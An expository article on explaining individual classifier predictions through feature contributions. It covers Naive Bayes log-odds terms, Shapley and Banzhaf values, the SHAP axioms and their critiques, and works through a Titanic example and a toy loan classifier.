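# Explaining Individual Classifier Predictions by Feature Contributions: Methods and Standards

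## What a feature-contribution explanation is

A classifier is a program that assigns cases to classes. For example, it might take a description of a loan applicant and return "approve" or "reject", or take a patient's record and return a diagnosis. In machine learning, training on past cases whose classes are known produces the rule for assigning classes. Features, such as income, age or blood pressure, describe each case, and a single case with its feature values is an instance. Most classifiers also produce a class score, often a probability, for each possible class. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) defines a classifier as a function from feature values to a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one per class.

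A feature-contribution explanation takes one instance and one class score and divides the score among the instance's features. Each feature's contribution is a signed number, positive if the feature's value raised the score and negative if it lowered the score. Much of the literature calls this number an "attribution". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) treats attribution as the narrow problem, within explanation, of decomposing a single prediction into amounts per feature.

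A feature-contribution explanation covers a single prediction. A lender may also want to know which features its classifier relies on across all applicants. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) distinguishes these two questions as local and global interpretability. The answers can differ a good deal. If few applicants have a guarantor, the guarantor feature may rank near the bottom for the model as a whole and still be the reason one particular applicant got the loan.

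### Transparent models and post-hoc explanation

Some classifiers, such as short decision trees, seem to need no separate explanation because a person can follow the steps from input to answer. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls this kind of understanding transparency. The term can mean that a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, that each part has an intuitive meaning, or that the training procedure has provable properties. Transparency doesn't depend only on the type of model. On Lipton's account, a deep decision tree or a linear model with very many inputs can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

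A post-hoc explanation accounts for a model's prediction after training, without changing the model. This lets people keep an accurate model instead of replacing it with a simpler one. However, Lipton points out that such an explanation often does not show how the model works, much as people may justify a decision by a different process from the one they used to reach it. Besides feature contributions, post-hoc explanations can take the form of similar past cases, counterfactuals (changes to the instance that would have altered the outcome) or generated text. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) describes post-hoc methods as routine in scientific machine learning, where researchers use them in the hope of learning about the phenomenon they are studying as well as the model.

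### A prediction that is already a sum

For one old and simple classifier, contributions fall out of the model's own arithmetic. Naive Bayes rests on the assumption that, within each class, the features are independent of one another. Write the odds of a class as its probability divided by the probability of the alternative. Under the independence assumption, the odds for an instance are the starting odds multiplied by one factor per feature:

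odds for the instance = starting odds × factor for feature 1 × factor for feature 2 × …

Each factor compares how common a feature's value is inside the class with how common it is outside. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of terms that each depend on one feature, and each term is that feature's contribution.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko illustrate this with a passenger on the *Titanic*, an adult woman travelling third class. Before anything is known about her, the model's probability of survival is 32%; with all three facts it is 67%. Her sex is the only feature that counts in her favour. Travelling third class counts against her, and so, very slightly, does being an adult. (She did survive.) The arithmetic can be followed in the passenger counts that Možina, Demšar and colleagues (2004), in *Nomograms for Visualization of Naive Bayesian Classifier*, give for the same data set:

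| | Survived | Died | Term in the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone aboard (starting score) | 711 | 1,490 | −0.740 |
| Female | 344 | 126 | +1.744 |
| Third class | 178 | 528 | −0.347 |
| Adult | 654 | 1,438 | −0.048 |
| Sum | | | 0.609 |

The entry for "female" is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the odds of survival among women, 344/126 = 2.73, to the odds for everyone, 711/1,490 = 0.48. The sum of 0.609 corresponds to a probability of about 65%, a little under the 67% in the later paper. The gap may come from how the probabilities were estimated, since Možina and colleagues mention alternatives to the plain frequencies used here.

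Few classifiers have a separate term for each feature. In a neural network or a large collection of decision trees, the effect of one feature usually depends on the values of the others. A general method therefore has to calculate contributions another way.

### Known and unknown features

The usual way to measure a feature's contribution is to look at how the score changes when the classifier has only some of the instance's feature values. Covert and colleagues found that 26 existing methods are based on this idea. Most trained classifiers need a value for every feature, so the method has to substitute other values for the missing ones. The source of these substitutes is called the reference, and it can be one fixed input or a distribution of inputs over which the method averages the score. Štrumbelj and Kononenko, for instance, average over every possible combination of feature values and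 weight each combination equally. Other references can lead to different contributions.

With a reference in place, the definitions are short. The starting score is the score when every feature takes its value from the reference. For any set S of features, the value function v(S) is the score when the features in S have the instance's own values and the rest come from the reference, minus the starting score. So v of the empty set is 0, and v of the full set is the whole amount that needs explaining. The marginal contribution of a feature i to a set S that does not contain it is the change that i makes:

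v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

Sarpong and Commey define v without subtracting the starting score. Marginal contributions are the same either way, since the constant cancels.

A toy loan classifier makes this concrete. It approves an application (score 1) if the applicant's income is stable and there is collateral or a guarantor, and otherwise rejects it (score 0). The applicant whose approval needs explaining has all three, and the reference applicant has none. The starting score is therefore 0, and the amount to explain is 1. Three features have eight subsets:

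| Features treated as known (S) | v(S) |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Income | 0 |
| Collateral | 0 |
| Guarantor | 0 |
| Income, collateral | 1 |
| Income, guarantor | 1 |
| Collateral, guarantor | 0 |
| Income, collateral, guarantor | 1 |

Even in this small example, a feature's marginal contribution depends on which other features are in the set. Collateral adds 1 to the set containing only income, but 0 to the empty set, the set containing only the guarantor, and the set containing both income and the guarantor. Income adds 1 to any set that contains collateral or a guarantor, and 0 to the empty set.

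One method removes each feature in turn from the complete application and records the drop. Income then gets 1, and collateral and the guarantor get 0 each, although the applicant would fail if both were removed. More commonly, methods combine a feature's marginal contributions across many sets. The Shapley value, for example, averages them over all orders in which the features can be added.

### Which class, and on which scale

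Someone has to make two choices before any of these calculations can start, and software tends to make them silently.

A feature-contribution explanation divides the score of one chosen class among the features. Štrumbelj and Kononenko usually choose the predicted class but allow any other; they could have explained the *Titanic* passenger's chance of dying instead. With two classes whose probabilities sum to 1, switching class only reverses the sign of every contribution. With three or more classes, it can also change their sizes. Suppose a hospital's triage classifier gives a patient probabilities of 20% for "immediate", 60% for "urgent" and 20% for "non-urgent", and that adding a blood-pressure reading changes these to 60%, 20% and 20%. The reading's marginal contribution is +0.4 for "immediate", −0.4 for "urgent" and 0 for "non-urgent".

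Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026) proved in *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* that any rule that keeps the standard Shapley axioms must treat each output separately. The Shapley approach therefore cannot provide one set of contributions covering all the classes together.

The other choice is the scale. A classifier's probability p can also be expressed as log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Both scales rank instances in the same order, but equal differences on one are generally not equal on the other. In the Naive Bayes model of the *Titanic*, being female adds 1.744 to anyone's log-odds of survival. For a passenger about whom nothing else is known, this raises the probability of survival from 32% to 73%, a gain of 41 points. For a child in first class, it raises the probability from 79% to 96%, a gain of 16 points. Effects that are additive in log-odds are therefore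 not additive in probability. Conversely, if two features each add 20 points to the probability, starting from 50%, the first adds 0.85 to the log-odds and the second adds 1.35.

The distortion is worst near 0 and 1, where even a large change in log-odds barely changes the probability. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, gives the example of an input with two redundant cues. Removing one of them lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, a substantial loss of evidence, but the probability falls only from 0.989 to 0.943.

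Changing the scale can change which feature contributes most. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows one model's important features in a different order on the two scales. In *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, Kumar and Chandran (2021) compared explanations of the log-odds, probability and final accept-or-reject decision of the kind of model a bank might use for credit. The contributions differed in size and sometimes in sign, and the feature with the largest contribution also changed.

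The disagreement in sign is the surprising one, and their formulas show where it comes from. Take a logistic model with two independent, normally distributed features, an average log-odds of 1, and an applicant who is exactly average on both features. This applicant's log-odds are also 1, so both contributions are 0 on the log-odds scale. On the probability scale, the applicant's prediction is about 73%, but the average across all applicants is only about 64%, because the curve flattens towards the top and applicants above the average gain less than those below it lose. The contributions must add up to this nine-point difference, so both features receive positive contributions even though their values are average.

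Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, found a similar effect in a language model, where predicting the next word fragment amounts to choosing among a very large number of classes. Across 120 questions, Nguyen used the same gradient-based method to explain the same output expressed as a raw score, a probability and the logarithm of that probability. The rank correlations between the resulting orderings of the prompt's parts ranged from 0.47 to 0.62, where 1 would mean identical orderings. The correlation was lowest between the orderings for probability and log-probability, even though these always rise and fall together.

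There are good arguments for measuring contributions in either log-odds or probability. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) recommends log-odds because probabilities are generally not additive, whereas many models compute log-odds as an approximate sum. *Rethinking Log Odds* (2022) argues for probability because log-odds are harder for readers to interpret. Multiplying the odds by five raises a 10% risk to about 36% and a 50% risk to about 83%, so the effect of the same log-odds contribution on a person's probability depends on their starting risk.

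Experiments have not settled which scale is better. Delaunay compared the scales using SHAP, a widely used implementation of Shapley contributions that offers log-odds as a standard option. Log-odds had no consistent benefit on ordinary text. On planted rules with near-certain predictions, it was better at recovering "or" relations between features and worse at recovering "and" relations. It is probably sensible to choose the scale on which someone will use the score and to state that scale next to the contributions.

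For the loan classifier, the plain 0-to-1 score is a better choice than log-odds, because the classifier's scores are exactly 0 and 1, where log-odds are infinite. One could clip the scores to 0.0001 and 0.9999, as Delaunay does with extreme probabilities, but the amount to explain would then be about 18.4, a figure that depends only on where the scores are clipped.

### What people want explanations for

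Lipton considers why people want explanations by looking at how developers evaluate classifiers. Measuring accuracy on test data requires only the predictions and the correct answers. If people know a classifier's accuracy and still ask for an explanation, they must care about something accuracy doesn't measure. For example, an employer screening job applicants wants decisions that are lawful and ethical as well as productive, but does not know how to write all of that into a single training objective.

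Lipton's survey of the literature found four such purposes that bear on prediction in general:

- Trust: confidence that the model will do well by the user's real objectives, or willingness to hand a decision over to it.
- Causality: clues to what produces an outcome in the world, which researchers could then test by experiment.
- Transferability: assurance that the model will hold up in conditions unlike those of its training data.
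- Informativeness: useful information for a human decision-maker beyond the prediction itself.

Lipton also lists fair and ethical decision-making, which overlaps with these other purposes. An explanation could serve one purpose and fail another, so Lipton asks anyone proposing a post-hoc method to state its objective and show evidence that the explanations achieve it.

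## Shapley contributions: sharing a prediction across all subsets

For contributions to serve any of these purposes, a method must first turn each feature's many marginal contributions into one number. When Štrumbelj and Kononenko took up the problem in 2010, they knew of only two other methods that worked for any type of classifier, both from 2008. Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko had published one, and Lemaire, Feraud and Voisine had published the other in *Contact personalization using a score understanding method*.

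### Hiding one feature at a time

Both methods vary one feature of the instance at a time and keep the others fixed. They average the scores over each value the feature could take and compare this average with the original score. They therefore measure only one marginal contribution per feature, the one it makes when all the others are known.

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko offered three ways to measure the change. Let p be the probability of the class with the feature's value known, and q the average probability with it hidden. The simplest measure is the difference, p − q. The information difference, log₂ p − log₂ q, expresses the change in bits. The weight of evidence does the same with odds:

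weight of evidence = log₂(p/(1 − p)) − log₂(q/(1 − q))

The choice can reverse a ranking, for the reasons of scale described earlier:

| Probability known / hidden | Difference | Information difference | Weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 / 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 2.58 |
| 0.99 / 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 3.46 |

Hiding one feature at a time and taking the plain difference in the prediction works well for models that add up their features' effects. *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2014) gives the example of the model 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 4, where both features are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. For the instance x₁ = 1/2, x₂ = 1/3, the contributions are +1 and −1. The prediction equals the average prediction, 4, and the contributions show that the two features' effects cancel.

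Hiding one feature at a time gives misleading scores when one feature can stand in for another. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's example is the logical expression "1 OR 1", which is true if at least one input is 1. If the first input is hidden, the result is still certain to be 1 because the second is 1, and vice versa. Both inputs therefore get 0, although nothing else could have produced the result. All three measures, including weight of evidence, give 0 because p and q are equal. In the loan example, collateral and the guarantor can likewise replace each other, so each scores 0 while income scores 1.

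The opposite error occurs when features matter only in combination. An applicant with a stable income and collateral but no guarantor would lose the loan if either the income or the collateral were missing, so each gets a contribution of 1. The contributions then sum to 2, although the total to explain is only 1.

The R package described in *Explanation of Predictions for Classification and Regression Models* still lets users choose Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko's method for its speed. The description includes a warning that the method may miss explanations that the model expresses redundantly.

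### Splitting the score into interactions

The remedy that Štrumbelj and Kononenko proposed in 2010 was to evaluate v for every subset of the features, and then to separate what each group of features does jointly from what its members do in smaller groups. They call these joint effects interactions. Writing I(W) for the interaction of the features in W, they require that

v(S) = the sum of I(W) over all subsets W of S

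with I of the empty set equal to 0. This fixes every term. A single feature's interaction is just its own value, I({1}) = v({1}). For a pair, it is whatever the pair's value leaves over after subtracting the two single terms: I({1, 2}) = v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}). Larger sets follow the same pattern.

Each interaction is then split equally among its members. A feature's contribution is the sum of its shares:

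contribution of i = the sum of I(W)/|W| over all sets W that contain i

where |W| is the number of features in W. The reason Štrumbelj and Kononenko give for equal shares is that the interaction would not exist if any member were missing, so all members are equally responsible for it. That is a judgement about fairness, and nothing in the classifier dictates it.

For "1 OR 1", all four combinations of inputs are assumed to be equally likely. Three of them give 1, so the starting score is 3/4. Knowing that either input is 1 makes the result certain, so v is 1/4 for the first input alone, for the second alone, and for both together. The single terms are 1/4 each, and the joint term is 1/4 − 1/4 − 1/4 = −1/4. It is negative because the second input adds nothing once the first is known. Each input gets 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8, and the two contributions sum to the 1/4 that needed explaining.

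In the loan example, no feature achieves anything alone, and collateral and a guarantor achieve nothing without income. Three terms remain:

| Interaction | Value | Income's share | Collateral's share | Guarantor's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, collateral | +1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | |
| Income, guarantor | +1 | 1/2 | | 1/2 |
| All three | −1 | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Sum | 1 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The −1 in the third row corrects for double counting. Income with collateral is enough for approval, and so is income with a guarantor. Without the correction, an applicant with all three would be counted as approved twice.

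### Averaging over orderings

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a group's earnings among its members, given what every smaller group could have earned on its own. Štrumbelj and Kononenko proved that their contributions are the same as the shares Shapley's rule gives, with features as the members and v(S) as the earnings of the group S.

The Shapley value is easiest to see by adding features one at a time. Starting from the reference applicant, reveal the real applicant's features in some order and credit each feature with the change it makes. In the loan example, one feature in every ordering turns the rejection into an approval:

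| Order in which the features become known | Feature that secures approval |
|---|---|
| Income, collateral, guarantor | Collateral |
| Income, guarantor, collateral | Guarantor |
| Collateral, income, guarantor | Income |
| Collateral, guarantor, income | Income |
| Guarantor, income, collateral | Income |
| Guarantor, collateral, income | Income |

Income secures approval in four of the six orderings, collateral in one, and the guarantor in one. Their average contributions are again 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

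Many orderings share the same marginal contribution, so the usual formula groups them by the set S of features that come before feature i. With n features in total,

contribution of i = the sum, over all sets S without i, of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The fraction is the proportion of orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three features, it is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each set of one feature, and 1/3 for the set of both other features. Collateral makes a difference only when added to income alone, so it gets 1/6. (Banzhaf values give every subset the same weight instead.)

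The two calculations agree because each value of v has the same total weight in both. For example, the value of the set {income, collateral} enters collateral's contribution through the pair's interaction, which is divided by 2, and through the three-way interaction, where it has a minus sign and is divided by 3. Its total weight is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, the same as in the formula above. Štrumbelj and Kononenko showed that for any number of features these alternating sums reduce to the fraction with the factorials.

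People might not prefer this answer to 1, 0, 0. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) discuss a similarly structured example from the philosopher Peter Lipton in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. Some beetles grow longer wings at certain temperatures if they have at least one of two mutations. When asked why a beetle with both mutations has long wings and another beetle does not, people are said to prefer the temperature as an explanation, because it was necessary and neither mutation was. Kumar and colleagues consider this preference incompatible with dividing the outcome among the temperature and both mutations.

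I think both answers are defensible because they answer different questions. If an applicant asks which single feature they could not have been approved without, the answer is income alone. If they ask what supported the approval, leaving out both collateral and the guarantor would mislead them, because the approval required one of the two.

### Four axioms

Game theorists usually defend the Shapley value by the properties it guarantees. Shapley proved that exactly one rule for dividing v satisfies all four of these axioms:

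- Efficiency: the contributions sum to v of the full set. For a prediction, they account for the whole gap between the starting score and the instance's score. Štrumbelj and Kononenko add that this makes contributions easier to compare across instances and models.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every set containing neither of them get equal contributions, as collateral and the guarantor do.
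- Dummy: a feature that never changes v gets 0. If the loan form also asked for a favourite colour and the classifier ignored the answer, the colour would get nothing.
- Additivity: if v is the sum of two value functions, each feature's contribution is the sum of its contributions under the two. When a model adds up the scores of many decision trees, one can explain each tree separately and add the results.

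In 2010, Štrumbelj and Kononenko identified efficiency, symmetry and dummy as the axioms of particular interest for explanation, but did not interpret additivity. In 2014, they interpreted additivity to mean that contributions add up across instances.

The dummy axiom gives a contribution of 0 to any feature with no effect, but a feature with a contribution of 0 may still be decisive. Suppose a fraud filter accepts a payment if the billing and delivery countries match. The reference payment has two domestic addresses, and the payment to explain has two addresses in the same foreign country. Starting from the reference, changing the billing country first turns acceptance into refusal (−1), while changing it after the delivery country turns refusal into acceptance (+1). The billing country's contribution is the average of these, which is 0, and the delivery country's is also 0. Yet the filter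 would have refused this payment if just one of its addresses had been domestic.

In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) took this further by building classifiers in which a feature of the greatest importance to the prediction gets 0, while an irrelevant one gets the largest contribution. They count a feature as relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of the instance's values that guarantees the prediction, whatever the other features are. A mild version of the conflict appears in "1 OR 0". The first input guarantees the result, so the second is irrelevant. Its Shapley value is still −1/8, because someone who knew only that the second input was 0 would lower their estimate of the result from 3/4 to 1/2. This value is a reasonable account of the input as evidence, but a poor guide to what the output depended on.

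For a model that is already a sum, the Shapley value agrees with older practice. In Naive Bayes, a feature adds the same amount to the log-odds whichever other features are known, so the weights on different subsets don't affect its Shapley value. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values*, a 2026 paper on the weighted Naive Bayes classifier, proves that with two classes, the log-odds terms and the Shapley values differ only by a shift that is the same for every individual. The shift comes from the reference. The *Titanic* passenger's term for sex was 1.744, and the average of that term over everyone aboard is −0.078, so with the passengers as the reference, the Shapley value is 1.822. *An Efficient Shapley Value Computation for the Naive Bayes Classifier* (2023) also found fair agreement between Shapley values and weight of evidence in tests on ten data sets.

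### SHAP: one form for several methods

By 2017 there were many ways of computing contributions, and little to say which was preferable. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, observed that six of them produce an explanation of the same form:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₘzₘ

Here zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, φ₀ is the starting score, and φᵢ is feature i's contribution. The explanation is a small model that turns a list of present features into an approximate score. One of the six methods, LIME, fits such a model to the classifier's behaviour around the instance. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation pass contributions backwards through a neural network. The other three, which include Štrumbelj and Kononenko's, were already based on Shapley values.

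Once the methods share a form, it makes sense to ask which numbers should go into it. Lundberg and Lee proposed three properties:

- Local accuracy: for the instance itself, the explanation gives exactly the classifier's score. This is efficiency under another name.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the instance gets 0. All six methods satisfy this.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature's marginal contribution to every set rises or stays the same, the feature's contribution must not fall.

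(The names can confuse. In *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), local accuracy is equated with "additivity" in game theory, a word that more often refers to the axiom about adding value functions.)

Some methods violate consistency, even though it seems a weak requirement. Suppose a lender gives a score of 0.8 to applicants with both a stable income and collateral, and 0 to everyone else, and that half of all applicants have each, independently. For an applicant with both, a decision tree that checks income first raises the expected score from 0.2 to 0.4 at the income check and to 0.8 at the collateral check. An older method, Saabas values, assigns each feature the change at its own check, so collateral gets 0.4. Now the lender adds 0.1 for collateral regardless of income, and the new tree checks collateral first. The expected score rises from 0.25 to 0.5 at that check, so collateral gets 0.25.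 Its contribution has dropped, even though adding collateral to any set of known features now raises the expected score by more than before. Its Shapley value, by contrast, rises from 0.3 to 0.35.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values have all three properties, so any method of this form that gives different values must violate local accuracy or consistency. Their version, SHAP ("Shapley additive explanations"), defines v(S) as the classifier's expected score when only the features in S are known. They also proposed faster ways to estimate the values, including Kernel SHAP.

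The theorem as Lundberg and Lee stated it is wrong, though the repair is simple. They claimed that symmetry follows from consistency and so need not be stated separately. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) gives a counterexample, a method that removes the features in one fixed order and credits each with the resulting drop in score. If the order for the loan applicant is collateral, guarantor, income, then removing collateral changes nothing, removing the guarantor loses the loan, and removing income changes nothing further. The contributions are 0 for collateral, 1 for the guarantor and 0 for income. They add up correctly, and they are consistent because each is a single marginal contribution to a fixed set. But collateral and the guarantor get different contributions only because of their positions in the order, which violates symmetry.

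Van Batenburg proves the theorem by adding symmetry as an assumption and restricting both symmetry and consistency to the features present in the instance. The thesis also corrects the printed formula, which counts absent features when it computes the weights. In one example with three features, one of them absent, the uncorrected formula gives contributions that sum to 1 instead of 2. Lundberg and Lee (2016) had listed symmetry as a separate assumption in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, a year before they dropped it.

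### How much the uniqueness theorems settle

Shapley contributions are often justified by uniqueness, because they are the only contributions that satisfy Shapley's four axioms. This argument requires the axioms to be convincing for classifiers, and additivity is the weakest of the four. Kumar and colleagues cite a game theory textbook's description of it as "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two", meaning symmetry and dummy. Additivity is also hard to interpret for a classifier that returns 0 or 1, because adding two approval rules can give an applicant a score of 2, which means neither approval nor rejection.

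Without additivity, the axioms would also allow the score to be divided equally among all features that have any effect. This division satisfies efficiency, symmetry and dummy, and would give the loan applicant's features 1/3 each. Additivity excludes it by letting Shapley break v into its interactions, divide each one separately and add up the shares.

Kumar and colleagues also argue that the result can be uninformative when a model is not additive. They consider a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of 0. If any feature is unknown, the expected product is 0, so v is 0 for every set except the full one and all features get equal contributions. With two features whose values are 10 and 0.2, each gets half of the score of 2. The equal split is reasonable in one sense, since replacing either value by its average of 0 makes the score 0. But it doesn't show that adding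 1 to the smaller value would raise the score by 10, while adding 1 to the larger would raise it by only 0.2.

One defense of additivity is that it is indispensable for models that are sums, as Kumar and colleagues concede. Equal division would give every active feature of a linear model the same contribution, regardless of the size of its effect. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) argues more generally that because contributions force a model into a sum, they should at least preserve any parts of it that are already sums.

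The other reply, which I find more persuasive for classifiers, is that the argument can do without additivity.

In 1985 the game theorist Peyton Young proved that only the Shapley value satisfies efficiency, symmetry and monotonicity, a property Lundberg and Lee call consistency. Consistency rules out equal division. Suppose a scorecard gives 1 point for a stable income and nothing else, so income's contribution is 1. If the lender adds 0.2 points for collateral, income still adds 1 point to every set, but equal division reduces its contribution to 0.6.

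Young's argument also gives the loan applicant's contributions, without adding value functions together. It uses two other lenders with unusual rules. Lender B approves applicants who have a stable income and collateral but no guarantor. Lender C approves everyone except applicants who have all three.

1. Lender C approves the reference applicant and rejects the real one, so the amount to explain is −1. The three features play identical roles, and by symmetry each gets −1/3.
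2. At both B and C, adding the guarantor makes a difference only when income and collateral are already known, and there it costs the applicant the loan. Consistency therefore gives the guarantor −1/3 at B as well.
3. Lender B rejects both the real applicant and the reference applicant, so the contributions there must sum to 0. Income and collateral play identical roles and get 1/6 each.
4. Collateral makes the same difference to every set at B as it does at the original lender. It therefore gets 1/6 from the original lender too. By symmetry so does the guarantor, which leaves 2/3 for income.

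Every step compares one yes-or-no rule with another. Anyone who rejects the result has to reject efficiency, symmetry or consistency, most likely efficiency. *Feature Importance* (2023), which concerns whole-model importance, questions why importance should add up at all when features interact, and *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) raises the same doubt about correlated features in that setting. The objection is weaker for a single prediction. Sundararajan and Najmi regard efficiency as part of the problem itself, since the aim is to divide up a particular difference in score.

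The theorems show how to divide a given value function v, but not how to choose it. Lundberg and Lee state theirs for a given way of representing absent features. Sundararajan and Najmi list several methods that all compute Shapley values but get very different results because they define v differently. In their view, this makes the uniqueness result meaningless. Even when the axioms hold for v, they may fail for the model. With some definitions of v, a feature that the model never uses can change v and so receive a contribution, even though the dummy axiom holds for v.

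Their own solution is to state the axioms for the model and fill in unknown features from one fixed reference input, as in the loan example. They call this version Baseline Shapley and prove a uniqueness result for it. Someone still has to pick the reference input, and the contributions depend on that choice. If the reference applicant had collateral but no stable income and no guarantor, income would get 1 and the other two features 0.

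## Banzhaf contributions: giving every subset equal weight

The Shapley value weights some subsets of features more heavily than others. The Banzhaf value is simpler. It is the equally weighted average of a feature's marginal contributions over all subsets of the other features. Both values come from game theory, where the Banzhaf value was originally used to study voting.

### From voting power to features

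Some American county boards used to give members different numbers of votes to reflect the populations they represented. In 1965 the lawyer John Banzhaf argued that a member's power depends on how often their vote changes the result, which can differ greatly from their share of the votes. According to the textbook publisher Macmillan's bibliography *Suggested Readings*, he used this measure to show that weighted voting on the Nassau County Board of Supervisors was unfair. He later analysed the Electoral College in *One Man, 3.312 Votes*. A New York court adopted his standard in 1967, in *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors*. The court observed that small towns with a seat each might be less able to affect legislation than if several shared one district.

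Suppose three council members have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a measure needs 51 to pass. The member with 49 votes has the same power as the member with 1, because each changes the outcome only when the 50-vote member votes for the measure and the third member votes against it. The toy loan classifier uses the same rule, with income as the 50-vote member and collateral and the guarantor as the other two.

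For a classifier with n features, there are 2^(n − 1) sets that leave out feature i, and the Banzhaf value is the average over them:

contribution of i = [1/2^(n − 1)] × the sum, over all sets S without i, of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

One can also picture a fair coin toss for each of the other features, to decide whether its value is known. The Banzhaf value is then the expected change in the score when feature i becomes known too. For income in the loan example, the two values compare as follows:

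| Features already known | What income adds | Shapley weight | Banzhaf weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Collateral | 1 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Guarantor | 1 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Collateral, guarantor | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Income's contribution | | 2/3 | 3/4 |

Collateral adds 1 to income alone and nothing to the other three sets, so it gets 1/4, and so does the guarantor. The three contributions sum to 5/4, but the score to explain is 1, so Banzhaf values lack efficiency. The excess comes from giving more than one feature full credit for the same approval. Hiding one feature at a time can also do this. Banzhaf values do satisfy symmetry, dummy, additivity and consistency.

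Banzhaf and Shapley weights diverge as the number of features grows. With 21 features, Banzhaf weights put about 96% of the total for each feature on sets containing 6 to 14 of the other 20, because most subsets are near the middle in size. Shapley weights give every size the same total, so those sets get 43%. The empty set and the set of all 20 get nearly 5% each under Shapley, but about one part in a million each under Banzhaf.

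The Shapley and Banzhaf values can also be compared through the interactions from which Štrumbelj and Kononenko built their contributions. The Shapley value gives each of the k members of an interaction 1/k of it, while the Banzhaf value gives each member 1/2^(k − 1). These shares are the same for a single feature or a pair, so the two values can differ only if three or more features interact, and they always coincide for a classifier with two features. For the loan classifier, the two sets of contributions differ only because of a three-way interaction of −1, of which each feature gets −1/3 under Shapley and −1/4 under Banzhaf.

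### Merging two features

In place of efficiency, Banzhaf values have 2-efficiency: if two features become one, the merged feature's contribution is the sum of the two it replaces. Suppose the lender's form combines collateral and the guarantor into a single item, "security", and the reference applicant still has neither. The score is now 1 only when both income and security are known:

| | Shapley | Banzhaf |
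|---|---|---|
| Collateral + guarantor, as separate features | 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3 | 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 |
| Security, as one feature | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Although the classifier, the applicant and the reference are the same as before, the Shapley total for the pair rises from 1/3 to 1/2, while the Banzhaf total does not change.

Ehud Lehrer used a reduction axiom of this kind in *An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value* (1988), together with three standard axioms. Merging is in fact enough to work out the Banzhaf values of the loan example from cases with two features. Treating collateral and the guarantor as one feature gives the pair 1/2. Treating income and collateral as one gives that pair 1, because together they secure the loan with or without a guarantor. The same goes for income and the guarantor. So 2-efficiency requires

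collateral + guarantor = 1/2

income + collateral = 1

income + guarantor = 1

and the only solution is 3/4 for income and 1/4 each for the others. With more features the procedure can be repeated, since the values for n − 1 features fix the sum of every pair among n features, and these sums fix the individual values.

Adding the three equations counts each feature twice, so the contributions must total 5/4. Therefore, no rule that agrees with the Shapley and Banzhaf values for two features can have both efficiency and 2-efficiency. Dividing the Banzhaf values by 5/4 gives 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, which sum to 1 but violate 2-efficiency, because collateral and the guarantor together get 2/5 instead of the 1/2 they would get as one feature.

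2-efficiency is useful when the boundaries between features are arbitrary. Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020), in *High Dimensional Model Explanations*, give the example of a film review containing the word "isn't". One parser keeps the word whole and another splits it into "is" and "n't". With Banzhaf values, the contributions of the two pieces sum to the contribution of the whole word, as long as the model's output is the same under both parsers.

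The guarantee applies only to the merged features. In the loan example, combining collateral and the guarantor lowers income's Banzhaf value from 3/4 to 1/2 (and its Shapley value from 2/3 to 1/2), because the average no longer includes the cases in which only one of the two is known. The number of fields a form uses for one topic can therefore affect the contributions of unrelated features.

Efficiency matters more when people use the contributions as amounts. If an insurer itemises a premium by how much each feature of a customer's credit record added to it, the items need to sum to the premium, and Banzhaf values are not guaranteed to do so.

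The uniqueness results for Banzhaf values don't depend on additivity either. Nowak (1997), in *On an Axiomatization of the Banzhaf Value without the Additivity Axiom*, proved that the Banzhaf value is the only value that satisfies symmetry, dummy, Lehrer's reduction axiom and Young's requirement about marginal contributions. Biradar, Viswanathan and Zick (2021), in *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens*, use a different substitute for efficiency, called total power, which requires the contributions to sum to the total of all features' average marginal contributions. Total power is a weak argument for the Banzhaf value because few people would want that total unless they had already decided to take plain averages, whereas 2-efficiency can be defended independently.

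### Counting changed labels in a data set

Datta, Datta and colleagues (2015) applied Banzhaf's idea to classification in *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory*. They wanted to know how much each feature influenced the labels in a whole data set, given only the cases and the labels an unknown classifier had assigned. Features could have more than two values, and no value served as a reference.

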